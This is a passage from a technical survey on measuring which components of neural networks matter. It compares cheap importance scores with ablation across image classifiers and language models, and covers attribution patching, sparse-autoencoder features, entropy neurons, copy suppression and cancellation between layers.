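(remaining distance from the initial weights)² ÷ (noise level)²

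Suppose two modules both moved 10 units in training. The first can return all the way to its initial weights, so its remaining distance is 0 and its criticality is 0. The second must stay 8 units from its initial weights and tolerates noise of only 0.1, so its criticality is 64 ÷ 0.01, or 6,400. The distance moved in training alone would rank the two equally. But measuring criticality requires repeated evaluation of altered networks, so it lacks the main attraction of screening, which is that it takes little computation.

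Fine-tuning allows the same kind of test, with the pretrained model as the earlier checkpoint. A researcher can check whether a fine-tuned model needs the changes in one layer by restoring that layer's pretrained weights and measuring what the model loses. Two related experiments measured something else. Subramanian and colleagues froze the positions of the largest LoRA updates before training, which let the rest of the update adapt. Pang and colleagues fine-tuned each layer of Llama-3.2-1B on its own and found that both the gain in mathematics and the loss of general ability depended on the layer. Their experiment shows what training one layer can achieve alone. When all the layers train together, several may learn the same improvement, and the model may not need the changes in any one of them.

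## How well the cheap scores predict ablation results

For whole layers, the cosine-distance score only weakly predicted the effect of removal. Researchers have run similar comparisons on smaller components. They ablate each component in turn, rank them by the change in the loss, and check how closely a score that takes less compute reproduces that ranking.

### Spearman rank correlation

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. Each of *N* components has one rank by ablation and another by the cheap score. If *d* is the difference between a component's two ranks, then

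*S* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*N*(*N*² − 1))

*S* is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose a score ranks four attention heads correctly except that it swaps the top two. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so *S* = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

The formula treats every component alike. This is a drawback when the aim is to find the few that matter most, because a score could miss a super weight and still correlate almost perfectly with ablation. For example, if a score ranked 4,224 components perfectly except that it put the most important one last, *S* would still be 0.9986.

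### Ablating every feature map

Molchanov and colleagues ran the classic test of this kind on the bird-species version of VGG-16. They removed its 4,224 feature maps one at a time and recorded how the loss on the training images changed. Many removals barely changed the loss, a few raised it significantly, and some lowered it slightly.

They ranked the maps by the absolute size of the change in loss because, when they deleted many maps in succession, this preserved more accuracy than ranking by signed change. A map whose removal helped the network could therefore rank as high as one whose removal harmed it, so the test measures influence on the loss, which is broader than necessity.

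They repeated the test with AlexNet, an older image classifier, and with two other datasets. The table gives the correlation between each score and the ablation ranking, calculated within each layer and then averaged.

| Network and dataset | Weight norm | Mean activation | Standard deviation of activation | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
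| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

Activation statistics beat weight norms on birds and flowers, but the order reversed on ImageNet, where mean activation was almost useless and weight norm nearly matched the gradient-based score. Architecture cannot explain the reversal, because AlexNet showed both orders. The bird and flower networks had first been trained on ImageNet, so their weight norms may still have reflected what mattered for that earlier task. That would explain why weight norms did poorly on birds and flowers, but not why activations failed on ImageNet.

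The correlations also varied between layers of the same network. In the bird version of VGG-16, they ranged from 0.12 to 0.57 for weight norm, from 0.41 to 0.77 for mean activation, and from 0.54 to 0.95 for the gradient-based score, which did worst in the middle layers.

#### Comparing maps in different layers

Finding the most important maps in the whole network requires comparing scores between layers, but the typical size of a score differs from layer to layer. Molchanov and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each score by the L2 norm of all the scores in its layer.

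| Score | VGG-16, birds: raw | VGG-16, birds: normalized | AlexNet, ImageNet: raw | AlexNet, ImageNet: normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Mean activation | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

In VGG-16, normalization raised the gradient-based score's correlation with the ablation results from 0.14 to 0.73. The raw scores had ranked maps in the first layers too high. But normalization discards any real difference in importance between layers, and on ImageNet it made the weight norm less accurate. The raw weight norm's correlation there was 0.67, higher than the normalized gradient-based score's and second only to Optimal Brain Damage's 0.72.

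### Gradient times activation

The gradient-based score is the absolute value of the gradient times the activation, |*ga*|. It comes from the first-order formula, *g* · (*a* − *b*), with the loss as the output of interest and the replacement value *b* set to zero.

A feature map has an activation at each of *M* positions in the image. Molchanov and colleagues average the products over those positions and take the absolute value:

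score = |(*g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂ + … + *g*ₘ*a*ₘ) / *M*|

They compute this separately for each image and then average over images. The order of these steps matters because gradients averaged over the training data are close to zero at the end of training. If removing a map would raise the loss by 2 on one image and lower it by 2 on another, the average signed change is 0, but the average absolute change is 2. If the changes follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, so the score measures how much the map's estimated effect varies between images.

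The gradient-based score takes the absolute value for each image before averaging, while the ablation ranking averages the loss over all images and then takes the absolute value of the change. A feature map that helps on half the images and hurts equally on the other half therefore gets a high gradient-based score, even though removing it leaves the average loss unchanged. The derivation alone does not guarantee the high correlations, which are an experimental result.

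Computing the score for every component takes one forward pass and one backward pass per example. Optimal Brain Damage took about 30 times as long to compute in the same experiments.

Activation alone is a better substitute for the gradient-based score at the bottom of the ranking than higher up. Among the 10% of maps with the lowest gradient-based scores, those scores tracked activation much more closely than they tracked the gradient. This fits the finding that output norms can identify attention heads that a language model can do without.

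#### Batch normalization and where to take the gradient

Gradient-based scores do not always rank components better than magnitude does. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison on newer image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The table gives the rank correlations with the ablation results across all layers.

| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11 with batch normalization | DenseNet-201 |
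|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 0.587 | 0.812 | 0.300 |
| Batch-normalization scale γ | 0.807 | 0.257 | 0.597 |
| 2016 gradient score | 0.287 | 0.968 | 0.472 |
| Gradient score taken after batch normalization | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.932 |

In ResNet-101, the 2016 gradient score predicted ablation results less accurately than weight norm. Within individual layers, weight norm did slightly better in all three networks. The scale γ, which Ye and colleagues had used for pruning, predicted ablation results well in ResNet-101 but poorly in VGG11.

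The improved score uses a gate, an extra factor *z*, equal to 1, that multiplies a channel. Setting *z* to 0 removes the channel, so the first-order estimate of the damage is the gradient of the loss with respect to *z*. This gradient equals gradient times activation, summed over the channel. That is the same product as before, but its value depends on where the gate is placed. In ResNet-18, a smaller network, moving the gate from just after batch normalization to just before it reduced the correlation for one set of convolutions from 0.955 to 0.275.

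A likely reason is that batch normalization cancels changes in scale, so reducing *z* from 1 to 0.99 before this step changes almost nothing downstream, and the gradient is close to zero. Reducing *z* to 0 removes all the variation in the channel, which may greatly harm performance, so the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of this larger change.

Even an accurate ranking goes out of date as pruning proceeds, because removing some components changes how much the network's performance depends on the others. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 without retraining it, rankings computed once, by ablation or by gradient, performed much worse than rankings recomputed during pruning.

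### Attribution patching and AtP*

Researchers studying language models often use activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value on a second prompt instead of with zero. For example, a researcher might run the model on "The capital of France is" but give one attention head the output it had on "The capital of Italy is", then measure how far the preference for "Paris" over "Rome" falls.

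Attribution patching estimates the result with the first-order formula:

estimated effect = (reference activation − clean activation) · gradient on the clean prompt

Gradient times activation is the special case in which the reference activation is zero. For each pair of prompts, two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of these estimates across pairs, so positive and negative effects on different prompts are less likely to cancel.

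They identify two ways this estimate can miss an important component. One is saturation, where a function becomes so flat that its slope can't be used to predict the effect of a larger change. When only one token's key vector changes, that token's attention weight is a sigmoid function of its match with the query. Suppose the input to the sigmoid is 10 on the clean prompt and −2 on the reference prompt. The attention weight falls from 0.99995 to 0.12. The slope at 10 is only 0.000045, so multiplying it by the change of 12 gives an estimated fall of about 0.0005, which is more than a thousand times too small.

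Kramár and colleagues fix the problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each altered query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two more forward passes.

The estimate can also fail when positive and negative effects cancel. A component may raise the correct answer's score directly but lower it indirectly through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 5% changes it to −0.9975 and reduces the estimated total to 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value.

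To reduce this problem, a procedure called GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculates every estimate, and averages the absolute values. Blocking the layer that carries the negative effect reveals the positive one. It needs one backward pass per layer, so takes much more computation than the basic method. Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained the largest errors that GradDrop corrected. In two of the three cases they highlight, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as cancellation would predict. The third component had no direct effect, so direct and indirect effects cannot have cancelled there.

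AtP* combines the exact attention calculation with GradDrop. On the language model Pythia-12B, the attention calculation accounted for most of the improvement for attention components. Across the paper's experiments, basic attribution patching found important components more efficiently than the other approximations tested, and AtP* improved on it.

### Features learned by sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers now rank learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, few of which are active at once. In the notation of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, it has two steps:

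feature activations = σ(*W*ₑₙ꜀*x* + *b*ₑₙ꜀)

reconstruction = *W*_dec × (feature activations) + *b*_dec

Here *x* is a vector from the model, such as the residual stream at one token, and σ sets most of the feature activations to zero. Each column of *W*_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. To ablate a feature, a researcher sets its activation to zero and passes the altered reconstruction to the rest of the model. Researchers can also screen features with little compute by how often or how strongly they are active.

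#### Firing rate

A feature's firing rate is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared firing rates with causal scores in 20 autoencoders of four types. In three types the correlation was negative, between −0.70 and −0.10, so rarely active features were more likely to count as causal. In the fourth type, TopK, it was +0.74. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the *k* largest activations at each token, which ties a feature's firing rate to its average activation. Activation is also a factor in the causal score, so the positive correlation comes partly from how the score is defined.

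"Causal" here means having a high gradient times activation, which is not the same as being necessary under ablation. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, Sarkar and Deka found that this score had a rank correlation of 0.838 with the effect of activation patching, 0.36 with that of zero ablation, and 0.19 with that of mean ablation. The last was not clearly different from zero. The *p*-value of 0.01 for zero ablation suggests a sample of only about 50 features, so both ablation estimates are rough. They are still too low for us to treat the firing-rate result as a result about necessity.

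Sarkar and Deka also compared autoencoders of different sizes for that layer. Going from 16,384 features to 1,048,576 increased the number that fired from 15,973 to 249,566, but the number above a fixed causal threshold rose only from 328 to 1,427. On these figures, the causal share of active features fell from about 2.1% to 0.6%, so screening by activity would produce more false positives in the larger autoencoder. However, this depends on the threshold. With a threshold ten times lower, the causal count grew 21-fold, faster than the number of active features, and the result failed a robustness test that the researchers had specified in advance.

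#### Selectivity

Researchers also look for features that respond to one concept and little else. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested whether the most selective features have the largest effects in GPT-2 small. The test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The selectivity of a "Mary" feature is its average activation when Mary is the correct answer, divided by its average activation when Mary is the repeated name.

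Over ten features, selectivity had a Pearson correlation of −0.56 with the damage from ablation. Ablating the most selective feature, for "Sid", which had a selectivity ratio of 321.5, lowered the correct name's lead over the other name by 0.34 logits. Ablating the feature for "Jane", which had a ratio of 18.8, lowered the lead by 1.16. But ten features are too few to establish a negative relationship. A correlation this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, and the Spearman correlation is weaker, at −0.41. The ratio can also be very large because its denominator is close to zero.

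A second experiment with the same features gives stronger evidence that a feature can activate strongly and still have little effect. Munigety rewrote the sentences in the form "it was John who handed a drink to". The features still fired strongly, but the average damage from ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. For "Sid" it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A screen based on activation would have missed most of this drop.

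#### Detecting an input and changing an output

The mismatch arises in part because features can have different functions. Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which respond to particular tokens, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely. For each feature, they used the unembedding matrix to list the 20 tokens that its direction most promotes. They then took the tokens that activate the feature most strongly, and the input score is the share of these that appear on the list. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much the probability and rank of the listed tokens rose.

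Among 100 random features per layer in two sizes of Gemma-2, those in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. Few features scored highly on both. For example, a feature in layer 8 that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. A feature in layer 22 that promoted the word "hair" had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0.

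This distinction is useful for steering, which means altering a model's activations to push its text towards a chosen concept. On one steering benchmark, removing features with output scores below 0.1 raised the result for layer 20 of the larger model from 0.293 to 0.546, and for layer 31 from 0.387 to 0.470. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to lower benchmark results from an earlier study. Filtering their own features raised the result by a factor of about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31.

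Steering tests the effect of amplifying a feature, which is closer to testing sufficiency than necessity. A low output score also does not show that an input feature is unnecessary, because later layers may use what it detects.

#### Massive activations and the ablation ranking

Ablation itself can give a misleading ranking of learned features when the model has massive activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK autoencoders several times on the same models, changing only the random starting weights. They ranked the features by the damage from zero ablation and looked for matching features in the other runs. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

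They trace this to the single direction along which massive activations make the residual stream vary most. In the affected models, that direction accounts for at least 93% of the variance. An autoencoder can reconstruct this part of the stream with one feature or with many different combinations of features, and each training run learns a different one.

Suppose the autoencoder rebuilds (100, 0) from two features that contribute (50, 20) and (50, −20), so their second coordinates cancel. Ablating the first feature leaves (50, −20), which introduces a value of −20 that was never in the model's own activations. The feature then looks important, but much of the damage comes from how the autoencoder happened to split the vector. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature outside the dominant direction reproduced 88–100% of the average damage.

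Delisle and Tan correct for this by removing the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back afterwards. In affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Penalizing the size of feature activations also worked, raising the share in GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9%. The two Gemma-2 models did not have the problem, and their top features recurred 87% and 92% of the time without a correction. An importance ranking that changes with the random seed is a poor standard for judging scores that take less compute, though a feature can recur without being necessary to the model.

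### Ablation rankings and retraining

Ablation may not measure the right thing when a researcher plans to retrain a network after pruning it. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) tested this in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* by training about 37,000 models. In their main experiments on image classifiers, they removed a random half of the filters in each layer, repeating this with many different sets. For each set, they recorded the training loss immediately after pruning, then retrained the network and measured its test accuracy.

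They compared the two measurements with Kendall's correlation, which is the number of pairs that the two rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. If the loss after pruning predicted final accuracy, the correlation would be clearly negative, since a lower loss should lead to higher accuracy. The last column gives the share of random sets that ended up more accurate than the set with the lowest loss after pruning.

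| Network and dataset | Kendall's correlation | Sets that beat the lowest-loss set |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 25.3% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 71.2% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.19 | 36.9% |

None of the correlations has the expected sign. Choosing the lowest-loss set still beat most random choices in the two ResNets, but it did worse than choosing at random in VGG19.

The relationship was much stronger in a tiny digit classifier with ten filters or neurons per layer, where the researchers could try every combination. Removing 20% of one layer's filters gave correlations between −0.60 and −0.76, depending on the layer. Removing half the filters from three layers together gave only −0.14. The correlation also weakened on harder datasets and in larger versions of the network.

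Molchanov and colleagues had seen signs of the same thing when they pruned AlexNet on ImageNet, retraining briefly between deletions. For a given number of deleted feature maps, the gradient-based score beat random deletion by only 1–10 percentage points. Retraining for longer between deletions improved both significantly.

These results limit what an ablation ranking can tell someone who plans to retrain, but they do not count against ablation as a test of necessity in the original network. The experiments removed large sets of filters at once, so they do not show how well the effect of a single removal survives retraining. Feng and colleagues accept that the loss after removal remains a useful guide for methods that skip retraining, such as SparseGPT. They also found that a pruned network's performance predicted its final result much better after a small fraction of the full retraining.

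## Large outputs that are cancelled or ignored downstream

A component can add a large vector to the residual stream and still have little effect on the model's output. Later weights may not respond to the vector's direction, or a later component may take the vector as input and write its negative. Another component may also add an opposite vector on every input, whether or not the first vector is present. The component's norm can be the same in all three cases. Ablating it should change little in the first two, but in the third it leaves the opposite vector uncancelled, which can change the model's output.

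### How ablation treats erased and offset outputs

Suppose component A adds 10*u* to the stream, where *u* is a unit vector, and the model works as long as the total along *u* stays between −1 and 1. In one network, component B writes −0.98 times whatever A wrote. In another, B writes −9.8*u* on every input. The table shows how much of *u* remains in the stream.

| Components removed | B responds to A | B is constant |
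|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A | 0 | −9.8 |
| B | 10 | 10 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Removing A is harmless in the network where B responds to it, because B's output disappears too. In the network where B is constant, removing A leaves −9.8*u* and the model breaks. A is causally necessary there only because B is present, since removing both does no harm. The two autoencoder features whose second coordinates cancelled are a similar case, because ablating one left the other's second coordinate uncancelled.

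A and B write the same pair of opposite vectors in both networks, so a researcher cannot tell the networks apart from intact runs. The researcher has to remove A and see whether B's output changes. Mean ablation does not help if A writes 10*u* on every input, because the mean is also 10*u* and A's output stays the same.

A component between A and B may also use A's output before B erases it. Removing A can then change the logits, even though almost none of that output reaches the end of the network.

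### An unread output can still change the probabilities

An output is ignored downstream only if neither the later layers nor the unembedding uses it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found through interventions that layers in the second half of a model have little influence on the computations in later layers. But their outputs still reach the logits, and the paper concludes that these layers mainly refine the next-token probabilities.

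A direction that all later weights ignore can still matter, because normalization divides the whole stream by its size. Suppose the final stream is (0, 1, 2) and the learned scale in RMSNorm is 1. The unembedding ignores the first coordinate and uses the second and third as the logits of two tokens. If a neuron then adds (10, 0, 0), RMSNorm divides the stream by a larger number, so both logits shrink.

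| Stream | Divisor | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | 1.29 | 0.77, 1.55 | 0.32, 0.68 |
| (10, 1, 2) | 5.92 | 0.17, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.54 |

The second token stays ahead, but its probability is much lower. If the researcher holds the divisor at its value from the intact run, removing the neuron doesn't change the logits, so its direct effect is zero. If the divisor can change, removing the neuron restores the token's higher probability.

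Whether the neuron helps depends on which token is correct. The usual training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct token's probability. The neuron raises this loss from 0.38 to 0.61 when the second token is correct, and lowers it from 1.15 to 0.78 when the first is correct. Checking only which token ranks first would show no effect in either case.

### Entropy neurons

Language models contain neurons that work in much this way. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) describes one, which the researchers found while examining the neurons with the largest weight norms. They expected these neurons to be important because weight decay penalizes large weights. Most responded mainly to the marker at the start of a text, and the researchers considered them relatively uninteresting. But the neuron with the 15th-largest norm in a version of GPT-2 Medium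 was in the final layer and still had less direct effect on the relative logits than any other neuron in the model.

To measure this effect, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix, which gives one number for each vocabulary token, and calculated the variance of those numbers. Low variance means that the neuron changes all the logits by nearly the same amount, which barely affects the probabilities. For example, logits of 1 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 4 and 5.

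They then fixed the neuron's activation at a series of values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Larger activations greatly increased the divisor in the final normalization and raised the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over tokens, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed. A neuron in the previous layer had nearly opposite output weights (cosine −0.886) and the opposite effect on entropy.

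These interventions force the neuron's activation to a chosen value, so they show what the neuron can do but do not establish what it does on ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues also saw cases where increasing the activation lowered the entropy, so they suspected the full mechanism was more complicated.

#### The effective null space

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains why a neuron with large weights can have little direct effect. The paper applies singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small. This splits the 768-dimensional residual stream into 768 perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how much the matrix stretches a vector in that direction. The values fall sharply to nearly zero around the 755th direction. The remaining dozen or so directions form an effective null space, so anything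 a component writes there has almost no direct effect on the logits.

Entropy neurons write almost entirely into this space. For a neuron with output weights *w*, Stolfo and colleagues measured the share of its norm there as

ρ = ‖part of *w* in the effective null space‖ / ‖*w*‖

This ratio is 1 for the neuron in the normalization example. A random direction in GPT-2 Small would have a ratio of about √(12/768), or 0.125, if the null space has 12 dimensions.

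They tested the mechanism by mean-ablating neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text and measuring the average absolute change in loss. They measured this once with the final divisor free to change, which gives the total effect, and once with it held fixed, which gives the direct effect. The two effects differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and for some of the six the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. The effects did not differ significantly for 100 random neurons.

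The share of a neuron's effect that comes through the divisor is 1 − direct effect / total effect. If ablation changed the loss by 0.010 with the divisor free and by 0.002 with it fixed, the share would be 0.8. In GPT-2 Small, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the highest shares. Stolfo and colleagues found a similar group of neurons in LLaMA2-7B, using the 40 least-stretched of 4,096 directions as the null space. They reported broadly consistent results for GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B.

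Because these experiments use mean ablation, a constant addition to the stream could not produce this result.

#### Confidence on ordinary and repeated text

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small reduces the model's confidence. When Stolfo and colleagues prevented the neuron's activation from rising above its mean, the loss fell slightly on tokens that the model already predicted correctly, but rose on tokens where the model had confidently predicted something else. This matches the pattern in the two-token example.

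They also studied repeated text, where a model can become very confident by copying what followed a phrase the first time. They repeated 100 tokens of web text to make a 200-token input. When they limited the same neuron during the second half to its mean activation from the first half, entropy fell by up to 70%, which shows that the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming even more certain.

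The signal comes partly from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. When Stolfo and colleagues made one of these heads attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation dropped considerably. Doing the same to two other induction heads had little effect alone, but lowered the activation further when all three were restricted together.

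#### Removing normalization

If entropy neurons work through the divisor, they should stop working in a model whose divisor cannot change. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) created such models by replacing the LayerNorm divisors in GPT-2 with constants, one at a time, and fine-tuning between replacements. The entropy neurons were inactive in the resulting models, as expected.

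The models still worked without LayerNorm, but their loss on a filtered set of mixed text was higher than the originals' by 0.086 for GPT-2 Small and 0.025 for GPT-2 XL. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap with models that had received the same fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues take this to mean that normalization provides a small but persistent benefit. However, the experiment changed every normalization step, so entropy neurons may not account for all of that benefit.

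The altered XL model also made a few extremely overconfident predictions on the unfiltered text, which raised its average loss from 2.44 to 130. Losing a mechanism that lowers confidence might have contributed. But excluding sequences with tokens missing from the fine-tuning data removed the increase, so unfamiliar text is at least part of the explanation.

Normalization also affects direct logit attribution, a common way to estimate how much a component contributes to each logit. The method multiplies the component's output by the unembedding while holding the final divisor fixed. Baroni and colleagues compared its estimates for GPT-2 Small's attention heads with the effect of subtracting each head's output from the final residual stream and recalculating the divisor. The average error was 49% of the average size of that effect, and it was zero in the model without LayerNorm. Attribution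 patching was not significantly more accurate in the model without LayerNorm, which suggests that normalization was not the main source of its errors.

Weight norm was more useful than direct logit attribution for finding GPT-2's entropy neurons, because direct logit attribution gives them scores close to zero. But Gurnee and colleagues still needed low logit variance to distinguish an entropy neuron from other neurons with similarly large norms.

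#### Copying from the prompt

Entropy neurons are active on repeated text, so *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these neurons affect a model's choice between a fact it learned in training and a false statement in the prompt. One prompt stated that Paris is the capital of Italy, then asked the model to complete "Paris is the capital of". The model follows the prompt if it answers "Italy" and its training if it answers "France".

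One experiment on Phi-1.5, a small open model, replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons in the last layer with their averages. The control did the same with 100 random sets of 12 other neurons. The table gives the share of answers that switched to the one in the prompt.

| Original answer | Entropy neurons ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Learned fact | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Neither | 2.5% | 0.3% |

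Entropy neurons suppress copying, but the effect is small. Few answers switched from the learned fact to the prompt; 99.5% of those that originally gave the learned fact stayed the same. The overall rate of change was in the top 1% of the random controls for Phi-1.5, but only around the 91st percentile for Mistral-7B and the 92nd for Pythia-1.4B.

The mechanism should produce a small effect. Tighidet and colleagues always took the most probable next token, so an answer could change only if another token moved into first place. In a model with RMSNorm, such as Llama-3-8B, a larger divisor shrinks all the logits by the same factor and cannot change their order. Any changes in that model's answers must come from the neurons' small direct effects on the logits.

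In the same study, the entropy neurons selected in Llama-3-8B by low logit variance and high ρ had smaller output weights than other neurons in the layer. Tighidet and colleagues therefore did not require a large norm. A weight-norm screen that worked in GPT-2 would have missed these neurons.

### An attention head whose output is erased

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of erasure in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. They tracked each component's output through the stream with a projection ratio. If *b* is the output and *a* is the stream at some later point, then

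projection ratio = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖²

A ratio of 1 means the full output is still present along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains. For *b* = (10, 0) and *a* = (1.2, 5), the ratio is 0.12.

On 300 samples of training text, the output of one attention head in the first layer had a ratio of about 1 until the end of the second layer. The median ratio fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in the third layer. Six of the eight heads in that layer consistently wrote in the direction opposite to the early head's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it.

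To test whether these six heads were responding to the early head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the inputs to their value matrices and changed nothing else. The early head's output then remained largely intact, with a ratio of 0.91 after the third layer's attention. This rules out a constant offset as the main explanation, because a constant would still have cancelled the output.

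The early head may still be useful. Components in the second layer can use its output before the later heads remove it, and Janiak and colleagues did not measure how much the model's performance depends on the head. They suggest that removing the output may free space in the residual stream for other information, but their results do not establish why the later heads remove it.

#### Misleading contributions to the logits

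Erasure makes direct logit attribution misleading because the method scores an output separately from the later outputs that cancel it. If an early head appears to add 3 to a token's logit and later heads subtract 2.7 in response, the early head still scores 3, although together they add only 0.3.

Janiak and colleagues measured these contributions to the difference between the model's two most likely tokens. The early head's contributions and those of the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.702. A fitted line had a slope of −0.613, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution. This is less than the 90.7% they removed along the output's direction because the two percentages measure different things.

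The researchers then wrote prompts to match tokens that the head appeared to promote. One ended with "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly predicted "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, the early head contributed substantially to the model's score for "bottom" relative to "top". But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its attribution score barely changed. The same test greatly changed the scores of four other heads, as expected for heads that use the prompt.

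The head's apparent support for "bottom" was therefore nearly constant and did not depend on the sentence's meaning. Averaging scores over prompts with different correct answers can expose this, because a constant preference for one word will sometimes favour the wrong answer. Janiak and colleagues recommend such averaging, along with activation patching. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, so it shows that strong erasure can occur but not how often.

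### Copy suppression

A later head can also cancel a prediction without erasing any particular component's output. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logits of tokens the model is about to repeat. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components may predict "love" because it has already appeared. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

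McDougall and colleagues checked both steps in the head's weights. The head should lower the logit of any token it attends to, and for 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. In a simplified test of attention, for 95.7% of the vocabulary, a prediction of a token matched that same token more strongly than any other.

They then ablated everything the head does except its negative effect on the token it attends to, and they kept that effect only for the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect, relative to a baseline that replaced its whole direct contribution with an average. They measured the effect by how far each change moved the model's predicted probabilities over a broad sample of web text.

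Earlier studies of narrow tasks found that heads like this one consistently favoured the wrong answer, so removing them could look beneficial. But on general text, the head lowers the loss because suppressing repetition helps more often than it hurts.

A suppression head also changes the effect of ablating other heads. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to the logit of "love", and the suppression head responds by subtracting 2. The copying head's direct effect is 3, but its total effect is only 1, because removing it also removes the subtraction.

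McDougall and colleagues measured this with sentences like those in Munigety's test, which name two people and then say that one of them gave something away, so the correct next word is the other person's name. After they ablated the three main heads that copy the correct name, two suppression heads accounted for 39% of the compensation by later attention heads, and other heads acted as backups. A component may therefore be making a large direct contribution even if it appears dispensable when ablated alone.

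### Cancellation between adjacent layers

The evidence from GELU-4L and GPT-2 Small concerns individual heads in small models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for cancellation between whole layers in seven families of open models. For each token, they calculated the cosine similarity between what one layer and the next add to the residual stream, then averaged over about 100,000 tokens.

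In five model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of adjacent layers tended to oppose each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. The outputs of layers further apart did not oppose each other on average, and GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show the effect.

A cosine of −0.2 means that, if two layers write vectors of equal length, the second removes a fifth of what the first wrote. This is much weaker than the 90.7% erasure in GELU-4L, but the effect is far too large to be chance, since the cosine of two independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of only 0.016.

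To test whether the second layer was responding to the first, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's output up or down in the second layer's input. Doubling that output made the second layer oppose it more strongly, and removing it often made the second layer write in the same direction as the first. At least part of the cancellation is therefore a response to the first layer's output rather than a fixed offset.

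One proposed explanation is that each layer suggests several features and the next layer removes those that do not fit. For example, in "1,808,202", a layer might suggest that the token "202" represents hundreds, thousands or millions, and the next layer might remove the wrong choices. The work that proposed this explanation did not test it directly.

#### Neurons that subtract when their gates are closed

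Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) offer a less selective explanation in *Closed Gates Leak*. In a gated MLP, one projection passes through a nonlinear function and then multiplies the other, acting as a gate. Common gate functions are slightly negative for negative inputs, so a closed gate does not quite output zero. With the SiLU function, a gate input of −1 gives about −0.27. If the other projection is 5, the neuron's activation is about −1.3.

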